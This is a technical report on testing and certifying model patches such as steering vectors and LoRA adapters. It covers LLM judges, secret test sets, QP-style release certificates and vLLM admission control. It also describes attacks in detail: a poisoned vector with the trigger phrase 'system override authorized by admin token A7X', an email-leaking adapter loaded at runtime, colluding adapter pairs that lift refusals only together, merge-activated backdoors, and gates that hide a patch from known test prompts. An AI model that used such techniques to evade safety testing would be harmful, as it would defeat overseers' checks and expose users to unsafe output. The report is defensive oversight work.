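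The unrelated trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", exposes a more serious weakness. It worked 79% of the time on average, and close variants also worked, but nothing else on the list did. When Lelle removed the trigger and its variants from the probes, the gap for two of the three poisoned adapters was no larger than for the clean one. The average did slightly better and clearly flagged two of the three.

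Searching for phrases that change the adapter's decision may work better than relying on a fixed list. In a small trial, a program that does this separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. Another published method, STRIP, ranked all three clean adapters as more suspicious than the poisoned ones. Lelle describes the poisoned adapters in this trial as fully backdoored, but they had only 15 poisoned examples, which gave about 31% success in the main experiment. The full comparison is still to come.

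For now, a reviewer should use a varied list of phrases, including citations, claims of authority, system messages, common opening words and phrases from the patch's subject. The equivalent test for a chat adapter would be to put these phrases before harmful requests and count how many requests the model answers, although Lelle tested only classifiers. A plain steering vector is less of a worry because it has no gate of its own and adds the same numbers whatever the prompt.

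### How far to trust automated judges

Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most researchers use language models as judges. Aidakhmetov and colleagues used a panel of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, all with the same instructions. All three agreed on 96.1% of 17,888 answers to harmful prompts.

Agreement can be high simply because most answers are safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

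κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed on 97.6% of answers, and each marked about 18% as harmful. Two judges who each marked 18% at random would agree about 71% of the time, so kappa is about 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Swapping the single judge for the panel changed the attack success rates by at most one or two percentage points. That hardly matters when comparing rates of 4% and 55%, but it matters more when a reviewer wants to tell 4% from 6%. The judges also shared one set of instructions, so they could all make the same mistake. Other judges agreed far less in tests by Xiong and colleagues.

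People should therefore check some of the results, for example by reading every answer that at least one judge flagged and a random sample of the rest. The sample needs to be fairly large. If someone reads 100 unflagged answers and finds nothing harmful, up to 3% of the unflagged answers could still be harmful, which is nearly as high as the 4% rate.

If judges mark looping or incoherent answers as safe, as this panel did, a patch that badly damaged the model could pass the refusal test. Counting these answers separately is better because the reviewer can then see whether the model refused or broke down.

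### Secret tests and limits set in advance

A maker who knows every test prompt can adjust a patch until it passes. An attacker could also add a gate that keeps the patch inactive on those prompts. Reviewers should therefore keep some prompts secret and run them on an isolated machine they control, so that neither the patch nor its maker can send the prompts elsewhere.

Outsiders can't repeat secret tests. One compromise is for the reviewer to publish half of the prompts and a salted digest of the rest before testing. The digest lets the reviewer later show an auditor that nobody changed the hidden half, and the reviewer can publish that half once a new set replaces it.

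Repeated attempts weaken any test. If a bad patch has a 5% chance of passing by luck, someone who submits 20 slightly different versions has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the results are independent. A release gate should count submissions and test each new one on some new prompts.

The reviewer should write down the pass limits, sample sizes and settings before seeing any results, then sign and date the file. Otherwise, they may be tempted to decide afterwards that a seven-point loss is acceptable, or to report only the strength that worked best. If someone later finds a mistake in a test, they should record both the original result and the corrected one.

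"No statistically significant difference" is a poor criterion for passing a model because a small test will rarely detect a significant difference. Goyal and Daumé's vector lost seven points on general knowledge, and a rule like this would have passed it. A safer rule is to state the largest acceptable loss and require the whole confidence interval to stay within it.

Suppose the limit is a five-point rise in harmful answers, and the rate goes from 1% on the base model to 4% with the patch. If the reviewer treats the two sets of answers as independent, 300 prompts per model give an interval for the rise of 0.5 to 5.5 points, so the patch fails because the top of the interval is above the limit. With 600 prompts per model, the interval is 1.2 to 4.8 points and the patch passes. Both intervals are entirely above zero, which shows that the patch has made the model worse, so whoever sets the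 limit is deciding how much harm to accept.

### The plan for the lowercase vector

The limits below are proposals for a low-risk chat product. A medical or financial service would need stricter ones.

| Test | Size | Pass limit | Honest vector | Poisoned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared effect | 300 ordinary prompts | At least 75% lowercase | 83% | 91% |
| Retained abilities | 500 knowledge and 500 mathematics questions, ignoring case | Loss of at most 5 points on each | Unknown | Unknown |
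| Plain harmful requests | 600 | Rise of at most 5 points | 4% answered | 55% answered |
| Jailbreaks | 100 requests with 25 jailbreaks | Rise of at most 10 points | Unknown | Unknown |
| Planted secrets | 300 conversations on ten subjects | No leaks | Unknown | Unknown |
| Recommendations | 110 questions on each of ten product types | No brand gains more than 10 points | Unknown | Unknown |

Aidakhmetov and colleagues obtained the known results from tests of 100 prompts. For the first four tests, the whole confidence interval must meet the limit. The jailbreak limit is looser because the repeated requests make that measurement less precise.

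The recommendation test compares many brands, so a few may gain ten points by chance. The reviewer should decide in advance to ask 300 new questions about any brand that gains that much, and judge the brand only on the new answers. Searches for brands and planted secrets must ignore case, or they will miss the answers this vector is meant to produce.

The secrets test is also weaker than its size suggests. Finding no leaks in 300 conversations gives an upper bound of about 1% on the overall leak rate, but each subject has only 30 conversations, so the bound for any one subject is about 10%. If the product has no tools, the reviewer can skip this test and state on the certificate that tool use isn't covered.

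At the recommended settings, the plan needs 5,800 answers from each model, or 17,400 in total for the base model, the published vector and one rebuilt vector. Aidakhmetov and colleagues ran about 350 evaluations of 100 prompts each in roughly eight hours of graphics-card time, with about half of them on a smaller model. Generating the plan's answers should therefore take less than a day on one data-centre card. Checking the judges' decisions by hand would probably take longer.

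## Deciding on release: what the pharmaceutical qualified person shows

Once a patch has been tested, somebody has to decide whether to release it. Drug manufacturers in the European Union face the same decision with every batch, and EU law assigns it to a named individual, the Qualified Person (QP). The company can't sell a batch until a QP has certified it. A patch certifier could work in much the same way, although parts of the system depend on laws and institutions that don't exist for patches.

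### How a batch of medicine reaches the market

Every company with an EU authorisation to manufacture medicines must name at least one qualified person (QP), and the law sets the education and experience that person needs, according to *Will the EU Concept of a Qualified Person spread the World?*, a 2021 industry news article. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice, describes the job.

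To release a batch, staff check how the company made and tested it, the QP certifies it, and the company then moves it into saleable stock. Before certification, the batch must stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another approved site. Companies can enforce the quarantine with separate storage and labels, or with software.

The QP must personally ensure three things before certifying a batch:

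- The company's manufacturing or import authorisation permits the certification.
- The company has met any extra requirements of national law.
- The certification is in a register.

None of these involves examining the medicine itself. The QP is also responsible for a further list of 21 points, which covers the technical work, but may delegate these tasks to trained staff or outside firms. They include documenting the whole supply chain, checking that the ingredients match the authorisation, comparing the test results with the specification, finishing any investigation into the batch, and considering whether an open complaint or recall rules out certification. The QP has to rely on the company's quality system for much of this, but needs continuing assurance that the reliance is "well founded".

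Some of that assurance comes from third-party audits. The QP must ensure that someone has assessed and approved each audit report in writing. Before certifying a batch, the QP must also know the outcome of any audit that critically affects quality. The report must describe in detail what the auditors examined, rather than just record a pass.

If something unexpected happens during manufacture or testing, the QP may still certify the batch, but only if the medicine and its ingredients meet their registered specifications. The company must also investigate, correct the root cause and conclude that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible.

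The register must stay available to inspectors for at least five years. The certificate has only seven items: the product's name, strength and packaging; the batch number; the destination countries; a statement of compliance; the QP's name; the QP's signature; and the date.

The law behind this system is about to change. The EU published Regulation 2026/2648 and Directive 2026/2649 on 3 December 2026, and they enter into force on 23 December, with most provisions applying from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines. *EU Pharma Package* reports that the new directive repeals Directive 2001/83/EC, the legal basis of Annex 16 for human medicines. *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*, from the EU's medicines agency (EMA), describes the two years before most provisions apply as a transition in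 which countries update their laws and regulators write new guidance. The QP role will probably survive. *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* reports that the qualification rules are in an annex to the proposed directive and have not been meaningfully relaxed.

### The same steps for a patch

Most parts of batch release have a counterpart for patches:

| Batch release | Proposed counterpart |
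|---|---|
| Registered specification | Test limits that the product's owner approves before testing |
| Batch number | Digest of the patch |
| Supply-chain document | The twelve-field record, including parent patches |
| Audit of a supplier | Review of the tests that the maker or a laboratory ran |
| Destination countries | The base model, settings and product that the certificate covers |
| Quarantine | Serving software that refuses any patch without a valid certificate |
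| Register | A permanent log of decisions, kept for at least five years |

The three personal duties also carry over to a patch certifier, who should confirm that they have authority to certify this kind of release, that the law permits the intended use, and that the decision is in the register. A fourth duty, proposed here, is to compare the digest on the test results with the digest of the file about to be released. Other people can run the tests for the certifier, but the results don't apply if someone swaps the file afterwards.

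The register should also include refusals. Otherwise, an author whose patch fails could take it to a colleague who doesn't know about the first attempt.

### How far the analogy holds

Patches are easier to certify than medicines in one respect. A laboratory that tests a few units of a medicine learns nothing directly about the rest of the batch, whereas two files with the same digest are identical, so tests on one copy apply to all of them. Annex 16 similarly lets a QP rely on tests of the first imported batch when several come from the same bulk product, but only with evidence about storage, transport, tampering and identity. Comparing the digests of two files takes seconds. The reviewer still has a sampling problem because they can try only a few of the prompts that users will type.

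People falsify medicines too, and the Commission revised Annex 16 partly to reflect EU law against this. One of the 21 points concerns safety features on the packaging. But a QP works for a licensed manufacturer that inspectors visit, while a patch certifier may be dealing with an anonymous maker who designed the file to pass the checks.

Settings matter more for patches than for medicines. A patient can take too many tablets but can't change what is in one, whereas someone who downloads the lowercase vector can change its strength or load it on a quantised model. A patch's certificate therefore has to cover its settings too.

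The biggest difference is that patches, unlike medicines, have no authorised specification. Regulators decide whether a medicine may be sold, and the QP checks each batch against the specification they approved. If the same person sets the limits for a patch and judges the results, they can loosen a limit to pass a patch they like. The product's owner should therefore approve the limits in advance and remain responsible for them, much as the holder of a medicine's marketing authorisation has ultimate responsibility for its safety and performance.

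There is no profession of patch certifiers either. A QP must know in detail the steps they take responsibility for and be able to prove continuous training. Until similar requirements exist for patch certifiers, companies could test candidates on a mixed set of files that includes known bad ones, such as the poisoned lowercase vector and the brand-promoting plugin, and appoint only people who reject the bad ones for the right reasons.

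### Release tiers by exposure

Requiring every hobbyist to do what a bank does would be absurd. The tiers proposed here depend on who could be harmed if the patch turns out to be bad:

| Tier | Who is exposed | Required checks | Who certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private use | The person loading it | Safe file format, matching base model and settings, declared effect, and a cosine check for steering vectors | Nobody |
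| Internal use | Colleagues | The private checks, a complete record, plain harmful requests compared with the base model, and planted secrets if the model has tools | Someone other than the author |
| Public sharing | Strangers, at settings the maker can't control | The private checks, a complete record, a signature over the whole bundle, plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, with everything untested marked as such | The author, if the certificate says so |
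| Production service | Customers, who may not know that the patch exists | All the checks above, all six behavioural tests with some hidden prompts, and recomputation or L3 build provenance | Someone independent of the author and of the team that wants the patch |

For an adapter at the internal tier or above, measuring how far the refusal direction drifts can replace the cosine check, but drift is only a warning sign.

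Public sharing requires fewer tests than production, even though it reaches more people than many production services, because people who download a patch can examine it and customers of a chatbot usually can't. A certificate for public sharing doesn't cover production, so a company that wants to use a shared vector in its product should run the production checks itself. Similarly, importers generally have to retest medicines inside the EU unless the EU has a mutual recognition agreement with the exporting country.

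A patch belongs one tier higher if the model it modifies can use tools. Kaplan's email-leaking adapter could do serious damage on a single researcher's computer, so private use of a patched model that can send email or read confidential files should require the internal checks.

The poisoned lowercase vector would fail the cosine check at the private tier. The brand-promoting plugin might get much further, because if a reviewer accepts its gate, none of the behavioural tests required below the production tier checks for biased recommendations. A company whose staff use a model to choose suppliers should therefore add the recommendation test at the internal tier.

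### A certificate for the lowercase vector

This draft is for a production chat service without tools. It follows the seven items of the medicine certificate and adds five that a patch needs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Product and strength | Lowercase vector; layer 18, strength 2, prompt tokens only, bfloat16 |
| 2. Batch number | SHA-256 digests of the vector and its signed record |
| 3. Destination | The named chat service, running Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the commit and digests in the record, with no other patch loaded |
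| 4. Statement | "I certify that this patch met every limit in the attached test plan at these settings, and that I know of no open investigation that should prevent its release." |
| 5. Certifier | Full name and role |
| 6. Signature | Digital signature over the whole certificate |
| 7. Date | Date of signing |
| 8. Evidence | Digests of the test plan, the prompts and the results |
| 9. History | Deviations, earlier submissions and refusals |
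| 10. Not covered | Tool use, quantised copies, other strengths, combinations with other patches |
| 11. Interests | Any employment, payment or shareholding that connects the certifier with the author |
| 12. Review date | Six months after signing, or earlier if the base model or serving software changes |

Nobody could honestly sign it on the published results. Four of the six tests have no results at all, and the test with plain harmful requests has no figure for the unsteered model. Even the declared effect narrowly fails, because the plan requires its whole confidence interval to be above 75% and the interval starts at about 74%.

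The vector therefore qualifies only for private use until someone runs the tests. It may well pass, since it would easily clear the first limit if its success rate stayed at 83% in a larger test.

### When a test narrowly fails

Suppose the reviewer runs the complete plan and the vector meets every limit except the one for plain harmful requests, which allows a rise of five percentage points. The base model answers 9 of 600 requests (1.5%), and 30 (5%) with the vector applied. The rise is 3.5 points, but the vector fails because the plan requires the whole 95% interval to stay within the limit, and the interval runs from about 1.5 to 5.5 points.

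The certifier should first look for a fault in the test. People reread all 39 flagged answers without knowing which model wrote each one. For this vector, someone has to convert every answer to lowercase first, or the readers will know immediately. If they found that the judges had mistaken three of the vector's 30 flagged answers for compliance and had marked the other 36 correctly, the interval would become 1.1 to 4.9 points and the vector would pass. Because three answers could change the decision, the plan has to set the rules for rereading before anyone sees the results.

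If the readers confirm all 30, the author might ask for a waiver, or for another 600 prompts in the hope of narrowing the interval. The certifier should refuse both. A patch that misses a limit is like a medicine that misses its specification, and the QP's leeway for deviations doesn't cover that. Extra prompts would be fine if the plan had provided for a second stage, but adding them only after a failure gives a bad patch more chances to pass by luck.

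The author can still lower the strength to 1.75 and submit again. That is a new configuration, so it needs new prompts and all six tests. The first test has to be repeated because a weaker vector may produce fewer lowercase answers. The new certificate would list the earlier refusal.

A different kind of mistake might be forgivable. Say the vector meets every limit, but the testers discover that they used a newer version of a library than the plan specified. The certifier finds out how this happened, has the testers rerun 100 randomly chosen prompts with the correct version and compares the answers. If they match, it's reasonable to certify the vector, record the deviation and add a version check to the test script. Otherwise, the testers have to start again.

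### Who should certify

Having the author certify the patch costs nothing extra, and the author understands it best. But the author also has the most reason to be lenient, and a dishonest author will certify a patch whatever its faults. Self-certification is tolerable for public sharing only because it gives people who download the patch something specific to check.

A separate team inside the AI company is the closest equivalent to the QP. Annex 16 allows only a QP of the manufacturer or importer to certify a batch of medicine. Internal certification works there because the law gives QPs personal duties and lets inspectors read the register. An internal AI team has no such legal backing, so the company needs to create some of it by giving the certifier a written right to refuse release and a manager who isn't responsible for launching the product.

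A hub such as Hugging Face could check file formats and signatures on every upload, but behavioural tests would take much longer. If each patch took a day on one graphics card, testing the 8,530 adapters in Kliukovkin's census would take one card more than 23 years. Testing only the most popular 1%, or 85 adapters, would take less than three months, which a hub could reasonably do. The hub still wouldn't know the settings and products in which each patch would be used, so the certifier should treat the hub's result as evidence and not as the certificate.

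Outside auditors have no product to launch, but their independence depends on the terms of their access. The agreements AI companies made with evaluators in late 2026 are useful evidence here, although they cover whole models and company practices and set no rules for patches.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks. One of Anthropic's criteria is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, quotes Anthropic as saying it can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and that METR may comment publicly on those redactions.

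METR is free to disagree with Anthropic and has done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of that freedom. For that report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, though METR could disclose that it had done so. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland accepted in a letter to a UK parliamentary committee that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026).

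OpenAI's arrangements, announced in November, are more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit and one of four assessors, states its terms unusually clearly in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment for the six-week pilot and controls its own report, but OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assessment by six people over four months, with a right to explain publicly what limited their work.

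Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz adds that the role of the interpretability company Goodfire looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. That may be useful engineering, but a supplier that helps fix a product shouldn't also certify it.

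Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, each company is supposed to have both an internal team and an external auditor monitoring model safety by 31 December, though missing the date carries no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Control standards and board reviews are not due until January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so the auditors are due before the standards. A patch certifier without agreed limits would also have to start work without set standards.

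For production patches, the best arrangement is probably a separate internal certifier, with an outside auditor retesting a random sample of its decisions. If a company has issued 100 certificates and 10 of them are wrong, an auditor who picks 20 at random has a 90% chance of picking at least one wrong one. The auditor should be free to publish a refusal, and the fee should be the same whatever the result. Secrecy is less of an obstacle than for a frontier model, because an auditor could publish everything about the lowercase vector except the hidden prompts. A medical or financial service should also have an outside laboratory run the refusal tests before every release.

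### Cost, delay and small developers

For a small model, most of the expense of certifying a patch is people's time, since a day on a data-centre graphics card costs $72 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. A third of the 17,400 answers in the plan come from the unpatched base model, and a company can reuse those for every patch it tests with the same prompts and settings. A team that makes several experimental patches a day still couldn't certify them all, and it shouldn't try to. Experiments can stay at the private tier until someone wants to release one.

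Delay is a more serious concern, because a patch may fix something that is hurting users now. In that case, a certifier could issue a provisional certificate once the patch passes the declared-effect and plain-refusal tests. The certificate would cover only a small share of users and expire after seven days unless the patch passed the rest of the test plan. Switching a patch off should not require a certificate.

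Small developers may fear that certificates will exclude them. The private tier has very few requirements, and authors can certify their own work for public sharing. But the jailbreak test alone needs 2,500 answers from each model, which is manageable for a model with eight billion parameters but expensive for one with hundreds of billions. If hubs hid every uncertified patch from their search results, well-funded companies would soon dominate those results. Hubs should instead label these patches "untested" and offer free tests for those that become popular. Some bad patches would stay in circulation, but that seems an acceptable tradeoff for keeping small developers, many of whom also find flaws in other people's work.

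### When the EU AI Act treats a modifier as a provider

A certificate doesn't determine who has legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too.

Under an indicative threshold in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. A modifier who crosses the threshold has a provider's duties only for the modification.

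Hardly any patch comes close. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the threshold is

(6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹²) / 3 = 2.4 × 10²³ operations

Making the lowercase vector requires running at most about 3,000 tokens through the model once. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes roughly 5 × 10¹³ operations, and the threshold is five billion times higher. Training an adapter on 15 million tokens would still fall short by a factor of more than 300,000.

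The threshold measures computing power, which has little to do with how dangerous a patch is. The poisoned lowercase vector and the email-leaking adapter are both far below it, so their makers would not become model providers under this guidance.

The Act's separate rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, has no compute threshold. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes another system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the provider's duties for it. A company that used a small adapter to turn a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants could therefore become the tool's provider, even if training the adapter took only a few minutes.

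## Controlling how patches are loaded, combined and recalled

A certificate protects users only if the serving software enforces it. Even if the lowercase vector is certified for strength 2 in bfloat16, an engineer could load it at strength 4 or on a quantised copy of the model, and users would get untested behaviour. The server should therefore perform what engineers call admission control, comparing every request to load a patch with the patch's certificate and refusing any request that doesn't match.

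### What the server checks

A company has to build most of this itself, because none of the eight steering tools that Yan and colleagues audited verifies signatures or digests. The sequence proposed here is:

1. Read the patch into memory and compute its digest, along with the digest of any configuration file.
2. Find the certificate for those digests and check that an authorised certifier signed it.
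3. Check that the certificate hasn't expired and that nobody has revoked it.
4. Compare the running base model, tokenizer, chat template and precision with those on the certificate.
5. Compare the requested layer, strength and token positions with the certified ones.
6. Check which other patches are active.
7. Load the copy already in memory, and log its digest, its settings, the time and who asked for it.

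The last step uses the copy in memory because an attacker could swap a file on disk after it is checked but before it is loaded. The checks take little time. At 1 GB per second, computing the digest of a 16 GB base model takes 16 seconds, and the server needs to do that only once, at start-up.

With the draft certificate in force, the server would treat requests for the lowercase vector like this:

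| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Strength 2, prompt only, bfloat16 | Load |
| Strength 2.5 | Refuse, because nobody has tested it |
| Strength −2 | Refuse, because it reverses the vector |
| Strength 2 at every token | Refuse, because the model falls into loops |
| Strength 2 on a 4-bit copy | Refuse, because the certificate covers only bfloat16 |
| Strength 2 alongside an adapter | Refuse, because the combination needs its own certificate |

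If the server can't reach the certificate register, it should refuse new patches. Stopping patches already running could cause an outage, so the operator might let them continue for a fixed period, such as 24 hours.

### Runtime loading in vLLM

In vLLM, the open-source serving engine, runtime loading of adapters is off by default. To enable it, according to vLLM's *Security*, an operator has to start the server with `--enable-lora` and set the environment variable `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING` to true. The server then accepts commands to load and unload adapters while it runs. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* guide warns against doing this in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment.

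Red Hat used runtime loading to demonstrate its email-leaking adapter. An attacker needs only one request each to load, use and unload the adapter. Afterwards the model is back to normal, and the server's log shows only successful web requests. Red Hat says the setting that allows runtime loading sometimes reaches production because teams copy a development configuration without reviewing it.

An access key on the server gives limited protection. The same key covers chat requests and the command that loads adapters, so any program that can chat can also load an adapter. Another command, `/update_weights`, changes the model's own weights and needs no key, so guarding only the adapter commands is not enough. vLLM recommends putting a reverse proxy in front of the server, a program that passes on approved kinds of request and blocks the rest.

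Two features of runtime loading make records unreliable. A client can replace an adapter while keeping its name, which is useful in reinforcement learning but means that the same name may refer to different weights at different times. An operator can also install a plugin that looks up unknown adapter names in a local folder or on Hugging Face. vLLM describes the Hugging Face option as insecure and not meant for production.

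Operators can instead load a fixed list of adapters at server startup with `--lora-modules`. Red Hat recommends this for production, with each adapter pinned by digest in a private registry, which is consistent with vLLM's own warnings.

Preloading doesn't verify anything, though. The option takes a name and a location, and vLLM's guide describes no digest or signature check. The guide's example points to a public Hugging Face repository without specifying a commit, so a restart could load a newer file. An operator can enter the base model's name, but vLLM uses it mainly for display. The seven steps therefore belong in the script that copies adapters to the server, and the server should have read-only access to the adapter folder.

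Some vLLM options change the patch itself. `--lora-target-modules` applies adapters to only some of the matrices they were trained for, and vLLM suggests using it to improve performance. The reviewer tested the full adapter, so the certificate should record this option too.

A company that serves hundreds of adapters may find restarts impractical. AIBrix is a system for managing vLLM servers, and its guide *Lora Dynamic Loading* lists the runtime setting as a prerequisite. A reasonable compromise is to give one small loader program sole access to the loading command. The loader would run the seven steps before passing on a request, and the proxy would block all other callers.

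### What a steering plugin may touch

The standard vLLM package prevents most methods that change a model's internal states, as *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) explains, so steering vectors usually reach vLLM through plugins. vLLM loads every general plugin it finds unless the operator restricts the list, so installing a Python package can be enough to activate one. It runs plugins as trusted code, without isolating them from the rest of the server.

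vLLM-Lens, one of the tools in Yan and colleagues' audit, gives a lot of control to whoever sends the request. In an example on its package page, vllm-lens' *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, the request carries the vector, the layer, the strength and the token position. The same request also names an adapter, so it combines two patches. The plugin then passes the vector directly to the processes that run the model, according to *vLLM-Lens*, a post introducing the tool.

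Researchers need to send their own steering vectors with requests, but in a public service this would let any user steer the model away from refusing. Under the proposed rule, users may request a certified patch by name, and the server supplies its numbers and settings. The proxy should delete any vector included in a request.

A plugin should also have only the permissions its job requires:

- It may change activations only at the layers on the certificate.
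- It may not change them by more than a stated amount.
- It may not open files or use the network.

For a plain steering vector, the server can enforce all of this by reading the 4,096 numbers and doing the addition itself instead of running the maker's code. It can also confirm that the activations at layer 18 changed by 2v, allowing for rounding, and that nothing was added anywhere else. If the vector's length is 4, the cap on the change would be 8 units.

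A patch with a gate is harder to control because the gate may need its own code. The operator could run that code in a separate process with no access to files or the network. The process would receive the activations at the declared layer and return a proposed change, which the server would check before applying it. For Llama-3.1-8B, that means copying only 8 KiB per token, but waiting for a reply at each token would slow the model down.

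These limits would stop some of the attacks described earlier but not others. The brand-promoting plugin stays within one layer and uses a short vector, so a layer limit and a size cap would both let it through. A server that accepted only the declared refusal vector would block it, because the brand vector isn't on the certificate. The poisoned lowercase vector breaks none of the rules, since it is about as long as the clean one and works at the declared layer. The email-leaking adapter doesn't need network access of its own because it uses the model's email tool. The operator would have to restrict that tool to contain the adapter, for example by allowing messages only to approved addresses.

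### The evidence for filtering activations

Yan and colleagues propose a more general defence, called Scrubbing, that monitors activations while the model runs. They report that it reduces the attack success rate of their brand plugin by 80%. A filter that detected malicious steering without advance knowledge of the plugin would be very useful, but the paper contains almost no evidence for Scrubbing.

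The 80% figure appears in the summary, the introduction and the conclusion. The methods chapter has Scrubbing in its title but explains only the attack in detail. It describes the filter as suppressing abnormal changes and adjusting how activations move from layer to layer, but gives neither the formula nor the threshold. The experiments chapter introduces four research questions but lists three, none of which concerns the defence. No table or figure shows which models or brands the researchers tested the defence on, how often it interfered with honest vectors, or whether an attacker who knew about it could get past it.

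The figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Attack success counts any mention of the brand, and for Coca-Cola on Llama-3.1-8B the plugin raised it from 26.7% to 97.8%. A filter that completely removed the plugin's effect would therefore cut the rate by 73%. An 80% cut would lower it to 19.6%, which is below the rate without the plugin.

Only five of the paper's 30 combinations of model and brand allow an 80% cut without this side effect, and all five involve Mercedes. The researchers may have tested the filter only on Mercedes, or the filter may also suppress ordinary mentions of a brand. Until they publish the method and results, an operator shouldn't count Scrubbing as a control. Checking that the server adds only the certified vector is simpler and doesn't require a definition of abnormal activations.

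### Patches that are harmful only together

Two patches can each pass every test and still be dangerous together. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) studies an attacker who uploads two adapters to a public hub and recommends using them as a set. Both work as described, one writing in a Shakespearean style and the other solving mathematics problems. The attacker trains them so that the model refuses harmful requests when either is loaded alone but complies when a user loads both.

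Ding tested this on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B, with adapters of rank 32. On Qwen, neither adapter alone got the model to answer any harmful request in the main test set. With both loaded, it answered 100% according to one automatic judge and 91.1% according to another. On Llama, the rate with both loaded reached 98.2%. Success rates were lower on a second set of harmful requests, probably because the training examples came from the same collection as the first set.

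The attack depends on the particular pair of adapters and doesn't need a trigger phrase or a jailbreak. Combining either adapter with a benign programming adapter didn't produce the effect. General knowledge scores hardly changed. PEFTGuard, the weight-based detector described earlier, classified both adapters as clean, although nobody had trained it on examples like these.

One possible clue in the sample answers is that both adapters respond to every harmful request with the same short sentence, while the unpatched model words each refusal differently. A reviewer who compared the adapters' refusals with the base model's might wonder why a poetry adapter had changed them. An attacker could easily vary the wording, so this comparison would catch only careless attackers.

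A similar attack still uses a trigger, but the trigger works only after the parts are merged. In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models this way, testing language models, text classifiers and image classifiers on 12 datasets. For the language models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B, the parts were adapters. The trigger succeeded no more often than random guessing before merging, but nearly every time afterwards.

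The backdoor worked with four common merging methods and still worked when the merge included other models. Existing detectors failed to find it in the separate parts, even when given the most information. The researchers advise checking the merged model.

In a third study, testing the parts would have helped. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made hidden changes to pairs of complete models from three families. The merged models gave harmful answers to 71.9 to 85.4% of harmful requests, compared with 1.9 to 24.0% when the researchers merged the unmodified versions. Even before merging, the changes raised the rate from 3.1% to 26.3% for a Llama 2 model and from 1.0% to 23.3% for a Llama 3 model. The paper describes the altered models as about as safe as the originals before merging, which is true for Mistral, where one model went from 25.0% to 23.1%.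 Both Llama models would fail the plain refusal test in the plan for the lowercase vector.

When no merge settings were specified, the researchers also chose the ones that did the most harm, so a user with other settings might see a weaker effect.

Patches made in good faith can also exceed a safety limit when combined, even if each one passes alone. Suppose two steering vectors for layer 18 each move the activations by 8 units, at right angles to each other, and each has a cosine of 0.08 with the anti-refusal direction. Both are under the suggested limit of 0.10. Together they move the activations by √(8² + 8²) = 11.3 units, of which 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 are in the anti-refusal direction. The combined vector therefore has a cosine of 1.28 / 11.3 = 0.11, which is over the limit. A reviewer can calculate this in advance for vectors at the same layer, but not for an adapter combined with a vector,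 because the adapter changes the activations that the vector acts on.

### Testing every set or listing the allowed ones

A company with 20 approved adapters has 190 possible pairs, 1,140 possible triples, and 1,048,555 possible combinations of two or more. If the full test plan takes a day per combination on one graphics card, testing every pair takes 190 days and testing every triple takes more than three years. Approving one more adapter adds 20 pairs and 190 triples.

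A quick screen takes much less computation. Colluding adapters like Ding's have such a large effect that 20 harmful prompts per set would reveal them. If a set answers at least 14% of harmful requests, 20 prompts have at least a 95% chance of producing a harmful answer. Screening all the pairs and triples would take 26,600 answers, which one card could generate within a day at roughly the speed of Aidakhmetov and colleagues' experiments. A public hub couldn't screen every pair this way, because the 10,000 adapters in Ding's example make almost 50 million pairs, which would take one card about 26 years.

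Even for 20 adapters, the screen covers only one kind of harm. It would miss Wang and colleagues' backdoors unless a prompt happened to contain the trigger, and it wouldn't detect leaked data or a bias toward a particular brand.

In production, it is better to allow only listed sets of patches. If a company's products use five pairs, the company runs the full plan five times. Each listed set gets its own certificate, which records the digest and weight of every patch in it. The weights are included because merging two adapters at half strength is different from adding them in full. The quick screen is still useful for choosing which sets to propose.

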